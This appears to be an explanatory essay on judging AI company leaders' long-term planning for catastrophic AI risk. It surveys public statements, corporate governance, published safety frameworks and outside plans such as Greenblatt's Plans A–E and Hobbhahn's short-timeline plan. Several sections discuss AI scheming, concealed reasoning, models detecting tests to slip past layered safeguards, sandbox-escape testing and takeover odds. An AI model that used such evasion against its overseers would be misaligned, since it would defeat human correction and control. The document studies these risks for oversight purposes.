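# How to assess the long-term planning and foresight of AI company leaders about advanced AI risks

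## What does it mean to judge an AI company leader's foresight?

A few businesses, usually called frontier AI companies, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of their leaders expect to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and most have said publicly that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Judging their foresight means asking how well they have anticipated these developments and what they have done about them. Outsiders cannot attend the meetings where companies decide these matters, so they have to rely on speeches, essays, policies, share prospectuses and the companies' conduct.

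### The companies and who runs them

The five companies discussed most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, covers nine, including Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude and went public in November 2026. Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and Michael Nicolls is now president of the AI division under Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

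Demis Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until August 2026, and older material gives him that title. He then became chair of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, now runs it as a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to the Axios article *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

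### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Companies define it differently, which makes predictions about it hard to score. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Musk drew a similar line on a podcast in 2025, between AI smarter than the smartest human and AI smarter than all humans combined, as Pillay reported in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* (2025). The word "superintelligence" has since become less precise. President Trump asked for AI in general to be called "Super Intelligence", and Musk responded by renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The phrase therefore need not refer to anything superhuman when it appears in an American official text.

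A company might get from AGI to superintelligence quickly through automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and each generation of models helps to build the next. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expect AI doing AI research to set the pace of development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. If they are right, developers will have less time to fix mistakes, and those mistakes will be more serious.

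Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend. If alignment fails in a system strong enough to resist correction, the result could be loss of control, meaning people can no longer correct or stop the system. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be uncontrollable if it were far beyond human understanding, as The Free Press Journal reported in *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Misuse is a separate danger, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon may be doing exactly what its user asked.

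A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to the protections they require. A capability threshold is the level of capability that triggers stronger protection. For example, a company might set a threshold at the point where a model could guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus. Once tests showed that a model had reached that threshold, the policy would require protections such as tighter security around the model's files and filters on its answers. Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025 and expanded it to cover more extreme risks such as "rogue AI", according to a collection of company statements that the Future of Life Institute updated that November.

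### Builders who warn

AI executives have repeatedly told the public that their own product could end in disaster, which executives in other industries seldom do. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories include Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

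The statement is weak evidence of foresight. It gives no date, no probability and no account of how extinction would come about, so almost nothing that happens could prove a signatory right or wrong. It does show that the signatories knew of the danger, so none of the three chief executives could claim after signing that it had not occurred to them. Altman had already acknowledged it in 2015, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

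Altman's tone has changed since then. The institute's collection includes both the early warnings and a 2025 essay in which Altman expected life through the transition to feel "impressive but manageable". By November 2026, Altman and Brockman were writing that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control in building it. Anyone who quotes a leader as proof of alarm or complacency should therefore say what year the quote is from.

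In Pillay's account, Amodei's case in 2025 for building advanced AI was that moving too fast could make people lose control of it, while moving too slowly could let authoritarian states win. In September 2026 he urged the whole industry to slow down. Altman and Brockman justify building advanced AI by pointing to gains in science, medicine and cyber defence. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI platform Hugging Face, told Pillay it was odd to think AI would be brilliant enough to solve the world's problems in ways nobody had thought of, but not brilliant enough to escape its controls.

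Mitchell's objection is strongest against leaders who promise the benefits and treat control as a detail. It is weaker against someone who openly says that control may fail and builds anyway because a worse builder would otherwise get there first. That position is consistent, but a person who justifies building a dangerous technology by being the more careful builder should explain fairly exactly what that care consists of.

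Other leaders have played the danger down. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed the statement when it came out. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears for human existence "complete B.S." in 2024, arguing that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Meta's president of global affairs spoke of a "moral panic". Zuckerberg's remarks were more mixed. He thought the worry about bioweapons made sense, and said he lost sleep over an untrustworthy government or company holding a very strong AI, but he classed deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks". At Google, Pichai told a 2025 summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The views of Mistral's leaders are harder to judge. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety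 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral was one of four companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the 2026 index, and a failure to answer is poor evidence of what a leader believes.

Sounding calm is not in itself a reason to rate an AI company leader's foresight poorly. A leader who has no plan because they think the danger is remote is at least consistent. They are still predicting that preparation can wait, and observers can check that prediction against events. A leader who says the danger is grave and near but has no plan for it fails by their own standard.

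### Foresight, plan, commitment, execution

Public argument about these people tends to run together four things that an observer can judge separately.

Foresight is seeing a development or a danger before it arrives. Dated predictions are the best evidence of it, because there is never a point at which an undated warning can be judged wrong. A plan is a stated set of actions for a foreseen danger, with their triggers, the people responsible, the resources and the dates. A commitment is a public statement that the company will do something, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Execution is whether the company did what it said it would do, in time.

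Amodei's message on the day Anthropic's shares began trading shows the difference between a commitment and a plan. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times published the text in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Amodei made this clear commitment to new shareholders who might not like it. But he didn't specify what evidence would be enough, who would weigh it, or what would happen to a half-trained model in the meantime, so any answers Anthropic has are in other documents.

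A leader can do well on some of the four and badly on others, as an invented case shows. Suppose a chief executive named Marta Lind writes in January 2024 that AI will be doing most of her company's research by the end of 2026. She adds that a flawed model could then pass its flaws to its successors faster than her staff could check them. She turns out to be right, almost to the month. But her plan for this danger is one line about investing heavily in safety, with no budget, no threshold and nobody who has the authority to stop a training run. Lind has also promised outside testers two weeks with every new model before its release, and her company keeps that promise every time.

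Lind has excellent foresight and has kept every promise, but her plan is close to worthless because the promise she keeps does nothing about the danger she foresaw. That danger arises inside the company, while one model is helping to build another, well before any release. Lind would rank near the top of the industry on kept promises and near the bottom on her plan. A rival who thought automated research was decades away, but who had rehearsed a shutdown procedure because an insurer insisted on it, would be better prepared than Lind despite being a worse forecaster.

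### The leader and the company

So far "the leader" has meant the company as a whole. That shortcut is much more reliable for some companies than for others, depending on who can make a decision and who can overrule it.

Treating the leader's view of the danger as the company's is nearly safe at SpaceX, where Musk holds about 82% of the votes, according to NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?* (2026). Even there, what the leader says and what the company publishes can differ widely. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that xAI's corporate communications contained nothing about extreme risks, though Musk had put the chance of AI going bad at 10–20% a year earlier. Because Musk has so much voting power, that omission reflects on him.

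Anthropic spreads power more widely. Its seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, so Amodei has one vote in seven, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the board but does not manage the company day to day. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust is meant to keep its five trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

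It is unclear how much the trust could do in a real dispute. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* described a provision that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The essay predates the share structure of 2026, so this concern may or may not still apply, but in general a right to overrule someone is of little use if others can remove it when it matters.

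OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all of the staff took his side, and within a week he was chief executive again, with a new board. The directors had the formal power to overrule their chief executive, but they could not enforce their decision.

Google DeepMind is the hardest case to judge, because Hassabis, who has the longest public record of warnings, no longer runs the laboratory. He may not have run it for some time, since Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had been in charge day to day even before August. Hassabis said his new role would leave room for long-term strategy, while Pichai made Kavukcuoglu responsible for all model development and research, as Daily Sabah reported in *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. The Future of Life Institute's collection quotes Hassabis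 and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, at some length on extreme risks, but has no entry for Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis therefore has the public record of foresight, but Kavukcuoglu carries out the work and Pichai has authority over both men. Hassabis's signature on the 2023 statement is little evidence of what Pichai would do if caution meant releasing a model months after OpenAI did.

A company's safety framework can also be excellent without reflecting what its leaders intend to do, because the specialists who wrote it may not set the release date, the computing budget or the hiring plan. Helen Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, told Pillay that there is often a disconnect between the idealism of public statements and the business logic behind decisions. For example, she said, teams several times had to skip steps to launch before a competitor.

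Texts that the leader signs carry more authority than unsigned ones but tend to be less detailed. Altman signed *Our principles* (2026), so a reader can fairly hold him to it, but it opens with human flourishing and who should hold power in the future rather than with thresholds and protections.

Delegation is not in itself a failing, since no chief executive writes every policy. A framework is the company's plan, whoever drafted it, if the board has adopted it, it names the person who can stop a release, and the chief executive cites it when explaining a delay to customers. If the chief executive can waive it just before a launch without telling anyone, it is better read as the safety team's advice.

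## What would an adequate long-term plan contain?

An outsider needs some idea of what a company's plan ought to cover before checking how precise it is, because a plan can have a trigger, a budget and a deadline and still address the wrong danger. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on "Existential Safety Strategy", meaning whether they have published a credible, detailed strategy for preventing AI catastrophes that covers alignment and control, governance, and planning. The institute grades this topic separately because, in its view, the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it.

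An adequate long-term plan has to answer five questions. How will the company keep its systems aligned, or contain them if they are not? What would make it halt? How will it stop a foreign state from stealing its models? What prevents a few people inside the company from using those models to seize power? Who governs the systems once AGI exists? A good answer to one question rarely makes up for the lack of another. For example, even excellent alignment work does little good if an intelligence service has copied the model, because the service can remove the protections.

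### How much time the plan assumes

Advice for a company with ten years to prepare is of little use to one with three months. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, sorts plans by the political will they require. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which provides about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months over competitors for safety work. Plan D leaves the work to a small team with limited computing power, in a company that mostly isn't interested, and under Plan E almost nobody tries to reduce the risk.

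Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. These numbers are one person's tentative guesses, but the ranking of the plans is useful even without them. A leader whose only plan is for every country to slow down together has a Plan A but no plan for the years in which other countries refuse.

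Three fuller plans make different assumptions about time. Hobbhahn (2025) wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* for a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company in Plan C's position. *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026) describes what the forecasters at the AI Futures Project want the American and Chinese governments to do together.

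### Keeping control of the systems

Hobbhahn's plan has two minimum goals. One is to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The other is to ensure that the first AI to speed up research greatly, say tenfold, is not successfully scheming, or pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The company will probably use that AI to do safety research on its successors, so a scheming AI could corrupt research meant to detect scheming.

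Hobbhahn's main defence depends on whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, stays readable and truthful. If it does, he would closely monitor that reasoning and the model's actions. If it doesn't, he would rely on control, in which developers assume that the model is scheming and arrange its work so that it still cannot do serious harm. The other method would be the backup. Hobbhahn also says that, to keep the reasoning readable, companies should accept running costs twice as high in ordinary uses and up to five times as high where the stakes are greatest. Assessors can look for a similar figure in a company's own plan, since it shows how much business the leaders would give up.

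At some point, an AI system becomes too capable to control. The Plan C roadmap therefore includes a handoff, in which the company lets AI systems it has good reason to trust manage the development of their successors. The handoff should happen once those systems are aligned and can do all the relevant work better than people can. Plan A delays this handoff for much longer. AI systems at about the level of top human experts would first spend roughly a decade on alignment research in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them.

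An assessor should treat a missing backup defence as a weakness, but reserve the harshest judgement for a company with no main defence. One commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan, taken literally, implies near-certain catastrophe for a company that monitors readable reasoning well but has no second line of defence, which is hard to believe.

### When to stop, and for how long

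In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's then chief executive all expressed support for the option of a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Hobbhahn's advice addresses the same gap. He thinks that if a company can manage only one part of a proper safety culture, its leaders should agree on what evidence would make them pause and then actively look for it. He also thinks they should decide beforehand which findings would lead them to do nothing, retrain a model or discard it. He does not say what the evidence for a pause should be.

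In the Plan C roadmap, the serious-danger phase begins when AI makes the company's research staff about three times as productive. By default, the company pauses when its models have enough general ability to take over both AI research and the continuing work of making AI safe. Waiting until then gives the safety researchers the strongest possible AI help during the pause. The company uses most of its lead on this pause but keeps some in reserve so that the AI systems it hands the work over to will not have to rush.

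This trigger would be hard to apply because no single test could show that the models had reached it, and staff who wanted to continue could always argue that they hadn't quite. The summary also describes the reasoning for this stopping point as fuzzy. But even a disputed threshold at least gives a board something specific to debate before the company spends the money.

Plan A adds that a slowdown can last only a limited time. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. A government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a runaway pace. Treaties also weaken over time, and better chips would eventually let small groups train dangerous models on hardware that nobody could track. These limits suggest that the work a slowdown is meant to allow should be done within a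 decade or two. A plan for a pause needs to specify what researchers will do during it and what result would justify starting again.

### Thieves and insiders

Hobbhahn asks for protection against theft that meets at least the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five security levels for model weights. The fourth level is meant to withstand routine operations by capable states, and the fifth their highest-priority attacks. He doubts that a company could meet all the requirements of the fifth within two or three years. Some measures take years to develop and will not feel urgent while there is still time to build them, so he concludes that they will exist only if a developer is already "acting now with a lot of foresight". Security spending is therefore a fairly direct test of whether leaders believe their own forecasts.

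The three plans are weaker on people inside the company. Hobbhahn would stop any employee from running large, unmonitored training jobs, and he would restrict most staff on the assumption that their judgement is unreliable. Yet he explicitly assumes that the leaders are trustworthy enough, and his measures do nothing to protect anyone from them. The roadmap is more disturbing on this point because it lists the leading company taking over the world as one possible way to stop competitors.

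Alignment does not remove this danger and could increase it. A chief executive who controlled an AI system that reliably followed orders would no longer need thousands of employees, any of whom might refuse. Plan A deals with part of the problem by giving each government's auditors access to the other's data centres. Around 2040, under the plan, fully aligned AI systems would hold the nuclear weapons and could refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup. That remedy works only if alignment research has succeeded, and few governments today would welcome it. A company could take more modest steps now, such as logging every instruction to its strongest models and letting people who do not report to the chief executive read the logs.

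### What happens afterwards

Several readers of Hobbhahn's plan objected that it gets one company to one trustworthy AI but doesn't explain what happens when others steal or reproduce it. Another objection was that the plan assumes governments won't act, and so leaves out work that could get them involved. One commenter suggested briefing senior officials, demonstrating dangerous capabilities, and working out what the trailing companies should do if one competitor pulls far ahead, including whether they should merge with it.

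The Plan C roadmap describes several possible outcomes. The leading company might find an alignment method cheap enough for competitors to adopt, outpace them, or persuade governments to regulate them. If alignment looks too hard for a handoff, the company could stop developing stronger models, let others overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research that it gives away. According to the roadmap, chief executives would almost certainly refuse to do this. The roadmap also considers emulating human brains in software, but this might take three to five years even with huge amounts of AI labour, so a company with a lead of a few months cannot treat it as a fallback.

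According to the paper, the most likely outcome of its plan is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, because a single company's lead is too short for anything safer. Plans are rarely this candid, but a company's own plan should be just as open about its chances. If the leaders think their best effort would probably fail without government help, the public needs to know while governments can still act.

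### What research on corporate foresight measures

Management researchers have tried to measure foresight in ordinary companies. *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) surveyed large European companies in 2008 and checked their performance in 2015. Of the 467 companies invited, 83 gave usable answers. A manager at each company rated 35 statements about its practices, such as whether staff often challenged basic assumptions and whether work on the future fed into strategy. The researchers sorted the statements into three groups, covering how companies noticed change, worked out what it meant and tried out responses, and scored each company by its weakest group.

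Ten more questions measured how much foresight the company needed, given how complex and changeable its surroundings were. Rohrbeck and Kum called a company "vigilant" if its practices matched its need and "neurotic" if they exceeded it. Companies that fell short were "vulnerable" or "in danger", depending on the size of the gap.

Only 36% of the companies were vigilant. Seven years later, vigilant companies made up 63% of the most profitable fifth in their industries and 24% of the least profitable fifth. Their average profitability was 16%, against an industry average of 12%. Their market value had grown by 75% on average, compared with 25% for the whole sample. The neurotic companies had the worst change in market value, a loss of 6%.

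To check whether well-run companies are simply good at both foresight and making money, Rohrbeck and Kum also compared preparedness with profits in 2008. The most profitable companies were less well prepared than the least profitable. This makes the later result more interesting, but the evidence is still thin. They had profit figures for 70 companies and market values for only 42. The vigilant group had about 20 companies, since the one that slipped down its industry's ranking made up 5% of the group. They counted any difference above 15% as significant and did not control for research spending or ownership.

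A bigger difficulty for AI companies is that the study measured success for shareholders, so a high score would not show that a company was safe. An AI company could make its shareholders rich for years while raising the chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Scoring a company by its weakest part is still a good idea to borrow. One aircraft manufacturer in the study gathered market research but didn't use it in its decisions, so its foresight work produced documents and no other benefit. An AI company with gifted forecasters would have the same problem if their forecasts could not affect release dates.

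### One in a hundred million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, sets a much stricter standard. In *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, Davies quotes him asking for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. Russell says the companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three.

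Those admitted figures come without a period, so comparing them with a yearly limit takes an assumption. Suppose that a leader means a 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly. If $p$ is the risk in any one year, the chance of getting through all ten is

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.90, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.90^{1/10} \approx 0.0105.$$

That is about 1.05% a year, roughly a million times Russell's limit. A 10% risk over thirty years is still about 0.35% a year, or 350,000 times the limit. A one-in-three risk over ten years is about 4% a year, or four million times the limit.

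The two figures describe related but different events. Russell's limit concerns loss of control, and people might lose control of a system for a week and regain it without a disaster. When leaders give a percentage, they usually mean the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong in some way, which could include misuse. They may also be thinking of the whole industry, whereas a reactor standard applies to one operator's plant. The factor of a million shows how far apart the two ways of thinking are, but it would be wrong to quote it as the amount by which a particular company breaks a rule.

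No company could prove so low a risk from its record, because doing so at the usual 95% level of confidence would take about 300 million years of operation without a loss of control. In such cases, engineers estimate the risk from the parts of the system instead. Suppose that a model makes one dangerous attempt a year and has to get past four safeguards, each of which misses one attempt in a hundred. If the misses are independent, all four fail together with probability $0.01^4$, or one in a hundred million. But if a shared weakness, such as the model's ability to tell when people are testing it, lets one attempt in a thousand past all four, the yearly risk is about one in a thousand, which is 100,000 times too high. Hobbhahn admits that his own plan mostly combines methods without strong evidence that they fail for different reasons, and he would like to see experiments that test this.

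No company has shown anything close to Russell's figure, so it cannot be used to tell the better companies from the worse. It is more useful as a basis for questioning a leader who offers a percentage about which event it refers to, over what period, and how much the plan would reduce the probability. Leaders who justify building by pointing to more careless competitors, as the Plan C roadmap does when it accepts substantial danger, need two such estimates, one for their own company and one for the competitor.

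### Planning when nobody knows enough

Some people who take the danger seriously think that detailed plans are a mistake. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* describes four helpful kinds of work that already exist (alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful but successful AI projects, and information security) and says that working on them is "about as much of a 'plan' as we need for the time being". Nobody knows which alignment methods will work on systems that do not exist yet, so a detailed plan will probably be wrong, and a company that has published one may feel bound to follow it. On this view, developers should instead build a slightly stronger model, study it, fix the problems they find, and repeat the process.

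Researchers at Anthropic give a reason to take this objection seriously. They write that people would ideally understand alignment thoroughly before models became capable enough to sabotage research, but they think it unlikely that anyone will do this adequately in time, and even less likely that anyone will know they have done it. The neurotic companies in Rohrbeck and Kum's sample are also a mild warning against putting more effort into the distant future than a company can use.

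The objection is right about technical detail, but learning step by step still requires some decisions made in advance. Suppose an audit finds a new model deceiving its users, and the company keeps retraining it until it passes after the fifth attempt. Hobbhahn notes that punishing a model for scheming may make it scheme less or may just make it better at hiding, so this pass is weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt. By then the release is late and everyone involved wants to believe the result. They need to decide before the first audit how many failures are too many and what they will do instead.

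Learning as you go also takes time, which automated research could remove. A fix that takes four months to develop is no use if a much stronger model arrives in two. *Introducing Plan A* argues that reacting to events as they come up will not be enough, because people cannot correct their course without some idea of where they are trying to go. A company facing uncertainty can reasonably leave its methods open, but it should still settle who can stop a training run and on what evidence.

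### A checklist

An outsider can assess a plan by asking seven questions about each danger it covers. A company may have to withhold some answers, particularly about security. Hobbhahn suggests that the company share the full plan with its own decision-makers and with outside experts under confidentiality agreements, and give the public as much detail as it can. The more the company withholds, the more the public has to rely on those experts to assess the plan.

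The last column gives a corrected version of the plan of Marta Lind, the fictional chief executive who expected AI to be doing most of her company's research by the end of 2026. The details in that column are also fictional.

| Item | What an outsider should look for | Lind's plan, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named | A particular event and how it would come about | A model that does our research passes hidden flaws to the next one |
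| Trigger | Something people can observe, which obliges them to act | Models complete half of our research tasks without human correction |
| Person responsible | A named post with the power to stop work, and a rule on who can overrule it | The head of safety can stop any training run, and only the full board can restart it |
| Resources | Staff, money and computing power reserved for the job | Forty auditors and a tenth of our research computing |
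| Date | A deadline that falls before the danger is due | Audits working by December 2025, a year before we expect to need them |
| Fallback | What the company does if the protection fails or is late | After three failed audits, we discard the model and return to the last one that passed |
| Outside check | Someone independent, with enough access to see whether it happened | An outside auditor sees every result and publishes a yearly summary |

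## What long-term plans have the companies published?

No frontier AI company has published a plan that covers every item on the checklist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a lot, but outsiders have to piece their plans together from executives' essays, research agendas by safety staff, and safety frameworks that change every few months. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute searched these papers for an explicit strategy to keep AGI aligned or under control. It found none at any of the three, but noted that all of them regularly update their research and planning on the subject. Meta and xAI had published less, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai had published no such strategy at all.

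The papers differ greatly in how much they affect what a company does. Staff have to follow a framework their company has adopted, but the people who approve training runs may never have read a researcher's essay.

### Anthropic

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argues that it should prepare for three scenarios because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a great deal of scientific work could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that governments and others could stop anyone from building such AI.

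The pessimistic scenario gives Anthropic a fallback, and companies rarely write down what they would do if their central project proved impossible. But Anthropic did not specify what would trigger this fallback. It warned that the signs might appear suddenly and be hard to spot, and said it should assume it might be in this scenario until it had good evidence otherwise. It did not say what evidence would settle the question or who would judge it. Anthropic would also have more to lose by raising the alarm now than in 2023, because it has public shareholders.

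Most of the remaining text is a research agenda. The Future of Life Institute counts six lines of work in it, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check, and testing for dangerous failures. Two essays from 2025 extend this agenda. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set a goal that interpretability tools should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, proposed running continuous, overlapping tests on models so that developers could catch a failed attempt at alignment and try again.

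Amodei's target is one of the few in this literature set for a specific year. But he wrote in the same essay that AI with the combined abilities of a country of geniuses might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If so, the tools could be ready only after the systems they are meant to inspect. The essay is also a personal one, so it shows what the chief executive wants but does not oblige Anthropic to hold back a model if the tools are late.

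Anthropic's obligations are in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had reached version 3.2 by April 2026. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated but non-binding goals. The compliance framework covers sabotage and loss of control, and sorts dangerous capabilities into two tiers, which it describes in words instead of numbers. According to the Future of Life Institute, the compliance framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy define the danger from automated AI research differently. Readers therefore have to consider both definitions to work out when Anthropic would act on that danger.

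Anthropic's plan goes further than the three outside plans described earlier in guarding against misconduct by people inside the company. Once its models reach the threshold for automating research, Anthropic promises to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious conduct by staff or by the AI systems themselves. It also recommends that the whole industry enforce usage rules against employees "up to and including the CEO", but it has not promised to do this itself. Some protections put a company at a disadvantage if competitors do not adopt them, which is a fair reason to recommend them for the whole industry. It is hard to see how this one would, since stopping a chief executive from misusing a model does not slow down its training.

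Anthropic also expects AI systems to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and admits that models good at deception could undermine that work. This makes outside checking more important. The policy requires at least one external reviewer when a Risk Report both covers models past the research threshold and omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic's own officers, board or trustees decide whether the omitted information meets that standard.

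### OpenAI's essays and its framework

Altman published *Planning for AGI and Beyond* under his own name in 2023. Its main idea was to release progressively stronger models so that OpenAI and society could learn from each one. Altman also wrote that at some point it might be important to get independent reviews before training new systems, and for leading developers to limit how fast they increased computing power. He did not say when that point would come.

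In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI described the development of AGI as continuous progress, having previously seen it as a single transformative moment. Its five principles were embracing uncertainty, using several layers of defence, favouring safety methods that improve as models do, keeping humans in control, and working with others. If AGI never arrives on a particular day, a company cannot wait for its arrival before acting, and needs thresholds along the way.

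OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025, sets two risk levels, High and Critical, for capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model that reaches High in any of these areas without sufficient safeguards. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The framework treats hiding abilities during tests and undermining safeguards only as research topics, without levels, although these abilities would matter most in a loss of control.

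OpenAI says this framework is partly out of date. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets new laws, and kept the older document as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting that older document, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical, the most dangerous category, for cyberattacks.

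### OpenAI's safety cases

The largest addition to OpenAI's published planning in 2026 is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that a training run will not cause harm outside the company, and divides it into smaller, testable claims. Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that OpenAI engaged in November, is assessing such claims. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four: that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

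OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing a framework for them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track whether it recognises that it is being tested, and keep records that nobody can alter. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well and conceal the rest.

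The guidelines are most definite about responsibility. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. These managers might include the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for a run should also be accountable for its safety case and any incident, and OpenAI suggests counting this in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Marta Lind's original plan had nothing like this. Individual vetoes would let a worried head of safety stop a run without persuading the other reviewers, though all of them still work for the same company.

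By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to others, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed computing environments). It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. Once a model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls around it.

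This order makes sense, but it makes OpenAI more dependent on alignment just as the model gains more opportunities to do harm. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. A convincing safety case for release would therefore have to include evidence of alignment that OpenAI lacked in September. Continued monitoring would help, but by Pachocki's account it was also unsolved.

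The September guidelines would let a safety chief stop a training run, but it is less clear who has the final say on a release. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group recommends safeguards for the finished model, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

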